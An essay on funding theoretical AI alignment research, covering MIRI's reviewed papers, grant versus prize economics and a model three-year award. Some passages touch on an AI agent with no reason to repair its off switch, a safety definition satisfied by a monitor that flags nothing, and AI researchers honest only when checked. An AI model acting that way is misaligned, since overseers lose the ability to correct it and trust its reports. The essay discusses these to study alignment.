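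Two more grants followed, of $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. A committee of staff and trusted advisers set both amounts by averaging its members' votes on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it wasn't providing as much oversight as it wanted, and that other donors sometimes thought it had investigated more deeply than it had. By then it was supplying about 60% of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020).

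### What the reviews could not settle

From 2017, MIRI's main effort was a different, mostly private project to find foundations for AI that did not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed", in the words of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI had announced its largest grant eight months before that update.

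This doesn't prove that the 2016 reviewers were right, because they had read agent foundations papers, and MIRI kept working on agent foundations on a smaller scale. The published reviews covered research that was no longer MIRI's main activity, and outside experts couldn't read most of what had replaced it. A funder who gives core funding based on past papers runs this risk whenever an institute changes direction.

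In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy again and put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and had found the public more receptive than they expected. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to become more intelligent. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed and argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

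The advisers' warning about deep learning looks right so far, because companies build all the leading models with it. But Resolution lists agent foundations among the theories it may develop, and expects that some of its ideas could improve existing language models. Ten years later, it is still hard to say whether $14.6 million was too much or too little.

### Reading a few works closely

Howard Hughes panels read five papers by each investigator. Open Philanthropy's reviewers read less, but *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the funder divided the questions sensibly among them. Outside specialists said what was new, whether the reasoning held up and how hard it would be for someone else to get the same result. Technical advisers said whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how far it went towards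 removing that obstacle.

The specialist who read the paper on self-reasoning programs estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper about as promising as other safety research, and another thought it less promising than usual. A funder needs to assess both difficulty and promise, because very difficult work may still be irrelevant.

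Specialists can also judge a paper by standards that its authors don't share. One professor objected that the algorithm in the paper "Inductive Coherence" took double-exponential time. For example, a calculation that needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps takes about 4 billion of them when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so any computable method was progress. Both were right about the algorithm, but they disagreed about whether to judge MIRI's work as a practical tool or as a theory of ideal reasoning.

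The choice of papers also matters. Soares found neither of the two papers that led to logical induction particularly compelling on its own, and thought the interesting part was the conflict between them. Reviewers who read one paper each would tend to miss that conflict. Soares also expected another MIRI paper to impress outsiders more than any of the four they received. A funder could avoid some of these problems by letting researchers choose their best work and add a page on how the pieces fit together.

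### Proposing ideas and breaking them

The Alignment Research Center tests a proposal by looking for a case where it fails. A funder can do the same by asking a theorist for a precise claim and paying two other people to spend a week trying to refute it.

In comments that Soares published with the reviews, Yudkowsky gave an example of how a broken proposal can still be progress. Stuart Armstrong had suggested making an AI agent indifferent to its off switch. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent and being switched off is worth 2. With a bonus of 8 for being switched off, the agent gains nothing by keeping people from pressing the switch. But it loses nothing if the switch breaks, so it has no reason to repair the switch. Yudkowsky wrote that the original proposal had completely failed, yet researchers who knew about it and its flaws understood the problem much better than before.

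Recording what each counterexample rules out is more useful than counting how many times people break a proposal, which is a bad measure of progress. A theorist who patches a definition after each of ten counterexamples may have learned less than one who finds the single reason all ten work.

A proposal may survive criticism only because its critics were tired or shared its author's assumptions. Critics may also be tempted to win with a far-fetched counterexample, so they should say what a real AI model would have to be like for the counterexample to matter.

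### Signs that a result matters

Yudkowsky expected usable safety techniques to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that a reviewer would think anyone could have found. If he is right, judging results by how hard they were to obtain penalises the best work. But his view is also convenient for researchers whose work impresses nobody, so a funder needs some evidence of value besides difficulty.

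A good result may remove a confusion, which a funder can check by asking whether informed people now agree on a question that used to divide them. Before a theory of logical uncertainty, for example, one person might say that an ideal reasoner must already know every digit of π, while another says that 1/10 is the only reasonable probability to give each possible value of a digit nobody has computed. A successful theory would let them agree on 1/10 and on the reason for it. The funder should ask people who did not write the paper, because authors nearly always feel that their own work has made things clearer.

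Other results show that an approach can't work. Maximilian Snyder's theorem about the shutdown problem, for example, showed this for agents that meet two plausible requirements. A reviewer can judge how useful such a result is by trying to name someone who would otherwise have spent a year on the approach.

Use by a rival group is better evidence of progress than praise, since rivals have no reason to use work out of politeness. This holds even for praise from outsiders, such as the favourable review of logical induction, which carried so much weight partly because it came from outside MIRI's circle. But use can take many years to appear, and if a funder announced that it would reward use by others, theorists in a field this small could easily arrange to build on one another's papers.

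### Predictions and reasons to stop

Before the reviewers started, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict what they would say. The table gives four of his predictions, with "so-so" in place of his "meh".

| Paper and question | Bad | So-so | Good | What reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning programs, outside view | 25% | 65% | 10% | "An important milestone" |
| Self-reasoning programs, importance for AI risk | 55% | 30% | 15% | "Fairly typical"; "less promising than usual" |
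| Inductive Coherence, outside view | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not "particularly interesting"; "not extremely impressed" |
| Inductive Coherence, importance for AI risk | 45% | 35% | 20% | Close to "less promising than usual" |

The forecasts were reasonable except in the first row. They show that Soares understood the critics, but not whether MIRI's theory was on the right track. A theorist could instead predict something about the research, such as a 60% chance that within a year they will have a definition that two named critics can't break in a week.

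*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff also write down forecasts when they recommend a grant. A sample forecast gives an 80% chance that an Oxford research institute will hire at least two postdocs by a certain date. Anyone can score that, but it doesn't measure the quality of the institute's ideas. If forecasters choose only events that are easy to score, they end up relying on the proxies the funder was trying to avoid. Forecasts about ideas need an independent judge, but Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the person who made a forecast usually scores it.

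Theorists can also write down in advance what would make them give up. If MIRI had done this for its private research in 2017, it and Open Philanthropy would have had specific criteria to discuss in early 2020, before the largest grant. But a fixed deadline could have ended Max Perutz's work on haemoglobin, which took 22 years. A missed target should therefore lead to a serious conversation with outsiders rather than automatically end funding.

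### Recording why reviewers disagree

A single score mixes an opinion about how likely a problem is to matter with an opinion about how much the work would help if it did. Open Philanthropy asked about them separately on its form. Both advisers who reviewed the paper on self-reasoning programs doubted that real AI systems would face the problem, but one called the paper a meaningful step forward if they did, and the other said it advanced a natural approach.

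Suppose two reviewers both rate a theory's usefulness at 8 out of 10 if its premise is true. One gives the premise a 5% chance and the other 40%, so their overall scores are 0.4 and 3.2. The average, 1.8, doesn't show that they disagree only about what future AI systems will be like. Having another mathematician check the theorems won't resolve that disagreement.

A funder can bring out such differences by choosing reviewers from several schools of thought. A theorist's allies understand the details but may share a mistaken assumption, while rivals may reject anything built on a premise they dislike. Open Philanthropy suggested that Christiano's optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of alignment, but it might also have reflected sympathy, since he had worked with MIRI. Readers can consider both explanations because Open Philanthropy recorded who was optimistic. For the later grants,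 it published only the amount and a general account of how the committee voted.

### Reports that reward negative results

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes two acceptable uses of the money: making progress, or finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Researchers who know from the start that either is acceptable have less reason to present a failure as a partial success.

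A useful report of failed research describes what the researcher tried, the first step that went wrong, and which similar ideas fail for the same reason. MIRI's 2020 announcement was unusually candid and gave donors a good reason to wait for a new plan, but it was less useful to other theorists, who couldn't see the research and didn't know which of Soares's three explanations was correct.

Rewarding failure tempts researchers to pursue bad ideas, which are easy to think of and easy to refute. Before the work starts, the funder should ask reviewers whether the idea has a serious chance of working. If they say it does and it then fails for a reason they hadn't foreseen, they have learned something.

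### How far experts agree

The MIRI reviews are too few to give a reliable measure of agreement. The unfinished paper on logical uncertainty got very mixed reviews. Both outside readers of "Inductive Coherence" were lukewarm and complained about its algorithm's running time, but one thought MIRI had chosen the wrong properties to study, while the other mainly wanted natural examples. The enthusiastic review of logical induction later came from someone as well qualified as the sceptics.

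Reviewers of ordinary British grant applications agree only weakly with each other, even though they can usually look at preliminary data. Reviewers of alignment theory are unlikely to agree much more.

Funders of basic science handle this disagreement by asking experts to read finished work and by judging it over long periods. In Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which helps divide block funding among universities, panels grade selected publications for originality, significance and rigour. Germany's Max Planck Society has outside scientists assess each of its institutes every few years. These reviewers usually belong to established fields whose members broadly agree on which questions are important. Alignment theorists lack this broad agreement, so a funder can copy the procedures but should trust the resulting grades less.

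### When AI writes the theory

Computers can now do part of a reviewer's job. A proof assistant such as Lean can establish whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions matter. Suppose an AI system defines a safe agent as one that never takes an action its monitor labels harmful, and proves that a particular agent is safe. The proof may be correct, but if the monitor never labels anything harmful, every agent is safe by this definition.

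As AI systems get better at mathematics, funders can also learn less about a theorist from the number and difficulty of their proofs. Resolution's founders point out that AI has already refuted a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had to estimate how long a graduate student would need to match a result, but that estimate is much less useful if an AI model could match it in an afternoon.

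*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research done largely by AI agents could go wrong even if the agents don't try to sabotage it. Alignment includes many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the agents' work would contain errors that people consistently miss. A company could then release a misaligned model because of a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much, since reviewers who share a misconception will approve the same bad argument.

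The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides alignment research by how people can check it. Experiments and formal methods can catch many mistakes, so AI could safely do much of the research they cover. Researchers could then use the results to help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research.

The difficult part of this plan is moving from research that is easy to check to research that is hard to check. An AI system that is honest when people can check its answers may not be honest when they can't, like the reporter in the diamond vault example. Recent results don't yet test this move. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks or automatic audits can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that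 is hard to supervise.

Two of Resolution's founders co-wrote the paper with Bowkis. Resolution replies that theory and experiments can each reveal false progress that the other misses, with experienced people choosing the definitions.

### A three-year plan for one theorist

Suppose a funder pays a theorist, Elena, $150,000 a year for three years to define what it means for a physical system to have a goal. The funder decides on renewal at month 24, so that Elena knows a year in advance whether her funding will continue.

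| Month | What Elena provides | Who reads it | Hours | What the funder decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two pages with her question, test cases, forecasts and a stopping condition | Grantmaker, a friendly theorist and a sceptic | 12 | Whether to start |
| 6 | A conversation about why the obvious definitions fail | Grantmaker and the sceptic | 6 | Nothing |
| 12 | A precise definition, or an explanation of why she has none | Grantmaker, and two people paid to break it | 85 | Nothing, unless she has done no work |
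| 24 | Up to three pieces of work and a page connecting them | Grantmaker, and three reviewers from different schools | 70 | Three more years, or a final year |
| 36 | A public report that includes her failed ideas | Grantmaker and the same reviewers, who score her forecasts | 12 | Nothing |

Elena chooses a chess program, a thermostat and a ball in a bowl as her test cases. Her definition must imply that the chess program has a goal and the ball doesn't, and explain why the thermostat does or doesn't have one. She predicts a 30% chance that a definition will survive the attack at month 12. She will stop if, by month 24, all her definitions have failed and she can't explain why.

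Elena's first idea is that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end state from many starting points. At month 6 the sceptic points out that the ball does this too. Elena adds that the system must find another route when something blocks it, but at month 12 one of the attackers points out that a river does this when it flows round rocks. Elena loses her 30% bet, and her funding continues.

In the second year she works out that both definitions failed because they use only a record of the system's behaviour, and anyone can invent a goal that fits such a record perfectly. She then tries a definition based on whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A chess program trained under new rules would change its moves, while the river cannot take consequences into account. Researchers at DeepMind proposed a similar definition in 2022, so the reviewers at month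 24 will want to know what hers adds.

Each reviewer separately says whether the reasoning is sound, how likely its premise is, how much the work would help if the premise were true, and whether they would fund Elena's next question. The funder renews the award if at least one reviewer from outside her school can show that she has removed a confusion, ruled out a family of approaches or produced something another group is using. Low scores from the other two reviewers don't prevent renewal, but the funder asks the supportive reviewer to answer any error the others have found. Elena's explanation for the failures would be enough if it is new and rules out definitions that others were still pursuing.

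The funding ends if no reviewer can make such a case, or if Elena has met her own stopping condition and has no better question. She would still have a year's salary while she wrote her report and looked for another post.

The readers spend a total of 185 hours on Elena. At $150 an hour, that costs about $28,000, or 6% of her funding. The grantmaker's share might be 25 hours over the three years. At that rate, one grantmaker could follow 20 theorists in a little over four working weeks a year, if enough other people were willing and able to read the work.

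## Which mechanism fits which alignment problem

A plan like Elena's suits a theorist who needs a salary, several years and persistent critics. It would be a poor way to pay for a large library of computer-checked proofs, or for a theorem that hundreds of mathematicians could attempt. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how to choose between funding methods, mostly for inventions. They find that the best method depends on what the funder and the researchers each know.

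### Who knows what

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, gave the first formal treatment, which compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, explain the reasoning by starting with a funder who knows what every project would cost and be worth. That funder should choose the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery. The choice changes when the funder knows less:

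- If only the researchers can judge what an invention is worth, a patent gives them a reason to judge well, because they lose their own money if nobody buys it.
- If the funder knows the value but not the cost, a prize lets researchers decide for themselves whether the attempt is worthwhile.
- If the funder only needs to find the cheapest supplier, and speed doesn't matter, an auction for the contract works well.

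In more complicated cases, the best arrangement combines fixed payments with prizes.

Patents are little use to someone defining what an agent is, because nobody would buy the definition. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) lists four conditions that favour grants: the work is worth more to society than to the market, other people benefit from free access to it, nobody can specify the result precisely enough for a prize, and the researchers can't fund it themselves. Most conceptual alignment research meets all four. A precisely stated conjecture doesn't meet the third, so a funder could offer a prize for resolving it.

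Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, distinguish known needs from scarce ideas. Sailors knew they needed a way to find their longitude, so a government could offer a reward in advance. An idea is scarce if nobody had thought to ask for it, so the funder can only set the reward afterwards. In Lyon, silk weavers who had improved their craft could petition a committee, which based payments partly on how many other weavers had adopted the improvement. Both kinds of reward need evidence of success that an outsider can check, or researchers may fear that the funder will refuse to pay.

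The funder also has to decide who bears the risk. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) points out that a prize guarantees the size of the reward but leaves entrants to pay for failed attempts. With a grant, the funder pays for failed attempts too.

Grants look like an odd bargain, since the funder pays first and can't get the money back. Maurer and Scotchmer explain that researchers do the work because they want later grants. Suppose a researcher has *n* fundable ideas a year, each costing *c* to carry out and attracting a grant of *G*. Pocketing one grant saves *c* but forfeits future gains of *n*(*G* − *c*) a year. At a discount rate of *d*, those gains are worth *n*(*G* − *c*)/*d* today, so the researcher does the work if

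*G* ≥ *c*(1 + *d*/*n*).

If the work costs $150,000 and the discount rate is 10%, someone with one idea a year needs a grant of at least $165,000, while someone with one idea every five years needs at least $225,000. The threat of losing future grants is therefore weakest for people who seldom have ideas, including many theorists. The model also assumes that researchers fail only by not doing the work. Maurer and Scotchmer accept that it needs changing if honest people can fail too.

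### What the research itself requires

These models mostly leave out researchers' day-to-day work. For *Beyond breakthrough research*, Laudel and Gläser (2014) interviewed 40 researchers, 32 of whom held European Research Council (ERC) grants. They traced how the features of each project created practical needs and identified which funding terms could meet those needs.

One physicist expected to spend at least two years building an experiment and another year getting data and writing the first paper. A standard grant of two or three years would have ended with nothing to show, which the physicist called a "three years black hole". Some humanities scholars had to keep a whole subject in mind and needed time to get back into it after every interruption. One had never applied for grants of €50,000 over two or three years because they wouldn't have covered a salary. This scholar needed time more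 than equipment or travel money, as do many alignment theorists.

Laudel and Gläser also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers may not know whether the effect they are looking for exists, or they may know what they want to achieve but not how. Both can require a long grant and a funder who tolerates failure. Only three interviewees thought they could have found an equivalent grant elsewhere.

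The study shows what researchers believed they needed, which isn't evidence that they achieved more with it. Most had just received large, flexible grants and had reason to think such grants were necessary. Laudel and Gläser also note that some risky research needs only a small grant.

### Four questions

Together, the economics and the interviews suggest four questions for a funder to ask about a problem:

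- **Can anyone state the target in advance?** If so, the funder can offer a prize or a contract. If not, the funder has to choose people and trust their judgement. Examples of good projects aren't enough. Open Philanthropy published a guide with about a hundred, across 21 research areas, but an example project is not a target that someone can hit or miss.
- **Can someone check success cheaply?** If checking takes months of expert reading, a prize open to everyone could overwhelm its judges.
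- **How many people and how much equipment does it need?** One theorist can work almost anywhere, but a team that trains AI models needs an employer.
- **How long before anyone can tell whether it is working?** A review that comes sooner will mostly measure something else.

The table applies the questions to four problems.

| | Conjecture about debate | Theory of how training shapes a network | Definition of agency or corrigibility | Shared dataset or tool |
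|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated in advance | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Cheap check | Yes, for a formal proof | For single predictions | Only for some errors | Yes, by users |
| People and equipment | One to three people | A mixed team with computing power | One or two people | 10 to 30 staff |
| Time to tell | Often not until the proof | Months for a prediction, years for the theory | Several years | Months after a first version |
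| Best fit | Inducement prize | Institute with core funding | Investigator award | Focused research organization |
| Runner-up | Project grant | Five-year team grant | Regranting | Competitive contract |
| Most likely failure | A correct but irrelevant theorem | Drift towards making AI more capable | Years spent on a framework nobody uses | Nobody adopts it |

### A conjecture about debate

Suppose theorists conjecture that the honest side wins a debate at least 90% of the time if the judge errs on fewer than 5% of individual steps and the question can be split into parts in a specified way. A funder could publish the conjecture in Lean and offer a prize for the first proof. The prize should also cover a disproof, because a counterexample would be just as informative and entrants would otherwise have no reason to report one.

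AI makes such prizes cheaper. The lone team in the earlier example needed a $4 million prize because its attempt cost $200,000. If a mathematician working with an AI system could make an equally good attempt for $5,000, a prize of $100,000 would be enough.

A prize should have a generous deadline. In 1879 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for showing by experiment that James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism were correct. Heinrich Hertz succeeded, but long after the offer had expired.

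A project grant is the second choice because it lets the funder choose who works on the problem. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a $100 prize with two possible entrants, whose costs are $60 and $70. If both enter, each expects to win $50, which is less than either's cost. Only one will therefore enter, and it may be the one with the higher cost. A grant would be better if only a few specialists could make a serious attempt.

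The main danger is that a theorem could be valid but describe debaters unlike any that training produces. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) suggests a partial remedy. In their model, the best way to buy an innovation combines a cash prize with a follow-on contract that favours the innovator if the idea turns out to be valuable. If outside critics think the theorem matters, the funder could pay the winner for two more years to test whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real models.

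### A theory of how training shapes what a network learns

A theory of training might predict which of two habits a small network will learn, and engineers could train the network to check. But no list of correct predictions would add up to the theory that alignment needs, which has to cover situations nobody can test. A prize for predictions would reward whoever found the easiest ones.

An institute can bring together the mathematicians, engineers and computers the work needs, and it can also combine what those people know. Suppose a mathematician could prove a result in a month but doubts that it would matter, while an engineer is sure it would matter but would need years to prove it, so neither starts. Gallini and Scotchmer show that patents, prizes and simple contracts can't solve this problem, because none of them combines the two people's information. Colleagues at an institute might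 combine it by talking over lunch.

A five-year grant to one team is the second-best option. It gives the team time to build its experiments, but the team may propose more cautious work than the funder wants. Four of the ERC grantees only half believed that the council wanted risky work, and paired a risky project with a safe one.

The institute is most likely to fail by drifting towards work that makes AI more capable, since anyone who understands training can also make it more efficient. An anonymous regrantor at Lightcone Commons raises this objection in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, and is mostly unenthusiastic about the science of machine learning unless researchers can explain how it would help align superintelligent systems. Ngo's warning about convenient explanations applies here, so the funder should also ask which results the institute would withhold.

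### A definition of agency or corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Nobody can specify what a definition of corrigibility must achieve without already having most of the definition. It may take years to show that a definition is good, although a critic may refute a bad one in an afternoon. The researcher mainly needs uninterrupted time, which an investigator award provides.

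Regranting is the second-best option because only one well-informed person has to see why the idea is worth funding. However, the grants are small. The anonymous regrantor expects most of theirs to be below $50,000, which would cover less than four months of work by a theorist who costs $150,000 a year. A good result could then lead to a longer award.

The most likely failure is that a theorist spends seven years refining a framework nobody else uses. Paying critics to attack the framework regularly reduces this risk. A funder could also copy the Lyon committee and add a small bonus, years later, for definitions that rival groups have adopted.

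A problem can also change type. Once a definition of corrigibility is precise, someone can state a conjecture about it and the funder can offer a prize. Once many theorems use the definition, an engineering team can put them into a library. So funders should ask the four questions again at each renewal.

Eliciting latent knowledge needs more than one funding mechanism. Its target is clear but solutions are hard to check, so small prizes for counterexamples suit it better than one large prize. It also needs long-term funding for a few people who know why the earlier proposals failed.

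### A shared dataset or tool

A focused research organization is well suited to building a collection of AI models with hidden goals, because the funder can describe the collection and users can try an early version. If several existing teams could build it with fewer than about ten people, a competitive contract would be cheaper than a new organization.

The finished tool may still go unused. In 1992 a contest offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, on condition that the winner sold 250,000 by 1997. Whirlpool won but sold only 200,000, so it never received the prize. The condition protected the sponsors from paying for an unpopular refrigerator. A non-profit could not survive losing the whole payment at the end, but a funder could hold back a tenth until several outside groups had used the tool.

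### Long awards and short timelines

Investigator awards suit exploration partly because they last five to ten years. But Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call for proposals that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and Resolution's founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. A definition may be useless if researchers finish it after companies have built the systems it describes.

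One response is to make short awards and renew the promising ones. The funder can then change direction as AI changes, and a bad award wastes little money. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts did this in the early 2000s, awarding up to $75,000 to explore an idea and up to $500,000 to develop it further. NASA took up one of the funded ideas, a magnetic sail that would be pushed by the solar wind. Critics said that another funded idea, a "hydrino" engine, contradicted known physics.

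Short awards work only if a quick review can tell a good idea from a bad one, which is doubtful for a definition of agency, and if researchers want the next grant. If a theorist sees a 20% chance each year that AI will make further grants irrelevant, the discount rate in Maurer and Scotchmer's model rises from about 10% to about 30%. The theorist with one idea every five years then needs a grant of $375,000 instead of $225,000 to stay honest. So the sooner researchers expect AI to make grants irrelevant, the less a funder can rely on the threat of non-renewal. It then matters more to choose people who would do the work anyway.

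Another response is to spend heavily now on several approaches at once. Suppose there are five approaches, each taking three years and each with an independent 10% chance of success, and decisive AI systems arrive in six years. A funder who tries them one at a time can try only two, which gives a 19% chance that at least one works. Trying all five at once raises that to 41%. It costs two and a half times as much, and teams can't learn from earlier attempts, but money left over after six years may be of little use.

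Large bets need enough good people to fund. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the funder's technical safety grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund. Doubling the money for theory might therefore fund weaker theorists or raise the salaries of those already funded.

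The case for keeping long awards is that nobody knows when decisive systems will arrive. Suppose a seven-year award produces a result only at the end, and the funder sees a 40% chance that it will come too late, which cuts the award's expected value by 40%. The long award is still the better choice if spending the same money on short awards would achieve less than 60% of what the long award would achieve if it finished in time. That seems likely for a problem that people can't solve in short pieces.

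Long awards may also help well before they end. A theorist who expects seven years of funding can start on the hard problem in the first month, although the survey of American professors suggests that many people without tenure won't. If AI systems start doing much of the theory, someone will have to judge their definitions, and a person who has spent three years finding out why the obvious definitions fail would be well prepared to do it. The anonymous regrantor wants to fund both the use of AI for ambitious theory and preparation for a future in which people have longer to work on it.

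Short timelines are a good reason to start long awards now and to ask for a public account of partial results every year, but a weaker reason to replace those awards with one-year grants. A large funder can afford long awards even if it misjudges several theorists. More money can't make one person understand a problem seven times faster, but it can buy parallel teams and computing power, so the argument for speed is stronger for institutes and tools.

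### Dividing a budget

The evidence for any one mechanism is too weak to justify spending everything on it. Suppose a funder has $30 million and thinks each of three mechanisms has an independent 50% chance of working in alignment. If a mechanism works, the first $10 million spent on it pays for five good projects, but the next $20 million pays for only five more because the best applicants are already funded. Spending everything on one mechanism yields five good projects on average, with a 50% chance of none. Splitting the money equally among the three yields 7.5 on average, with a 12.5% chance of none.

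The gain from combining mechanisms depends on their failing for different reasons. Bad wording can ruin a prize without affecting an investigator award, which is more likely to fail because the funder chose the wrong person. But if one grantmaker writes the prize rules, picks the investigators and appoints the institute's director, one mistaken belief about alignment can make all three fail.

Research on nuclear fusion shows why funders should keep funding some alternatives even after one approach moves ahead. Maurer and Scotchmer count at least twenty approaches, nearly all of which physicists understood by 1952. When a Soviet design called the tokamak did well in the 1960s, funders around the world moved money towards it, and by 1972 other countries had finished or started at least 17 tokamaks. The shift was reasonable given the evidence, but a laser experiment in 2022 was the first to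 release more fusion energy than it delivered to its fuel target.

Here is one way to divide $100 million over seven years. The amounts are illustrative.

| Purpose | Amount | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of training | $28m | An institute of 20 people at $200,000 a year each |
| Shared tool | $25m | One focused research organization |
| Definitions | $21m | 20 investigator awards of $1.05 million |
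| First attempts at any problem | $8m | 160 regrants of $50,000 |
| Conjectures | $6m | Prizes, paid only if someone wins |
| Reserve | $12m | Follow-on funding for whatever works |

A funder with $10 million shouldn't copy this table at a tenth of the size. It would have $2.5 million for a focused research organization that needs at least $20 million, and its institute would have only two people. Even the largest funders give something up by splitting their money among mechanisms. The $72 million that this budget spends outside the institute could have made the institute more than three times as large, with more theories studied in one place and better security for the AI models it uses.

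Mixing mechanisms also takes staff with a range of skills. Hazell points out that grantmakers look for founders and think up new grants as well as read applications. Someone who is good at recruiting the head of an engineering team may be bad at wording a prize or following an argument about agency. A small funder would probably do better to learn one mechanism well and leave the rest to other funders. That works only if funders know which mechanisms the others are using, but public databases sort grants by subject, not by mechanism.

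Funders should be wary of dividing money among fields in proportion to the applications each receives. Carnehl and colleagues show that under this rule, weak applicants avoid fields where reviewers can judge them accurately and apply where the judging is noisy and they might get lucky. The noisy fields then receive more money, which attracts still more applicants. Conceptual alignment research is very hard to judge, so receiving many proposals would be poor evidence that it deserved a larger share of the budget.
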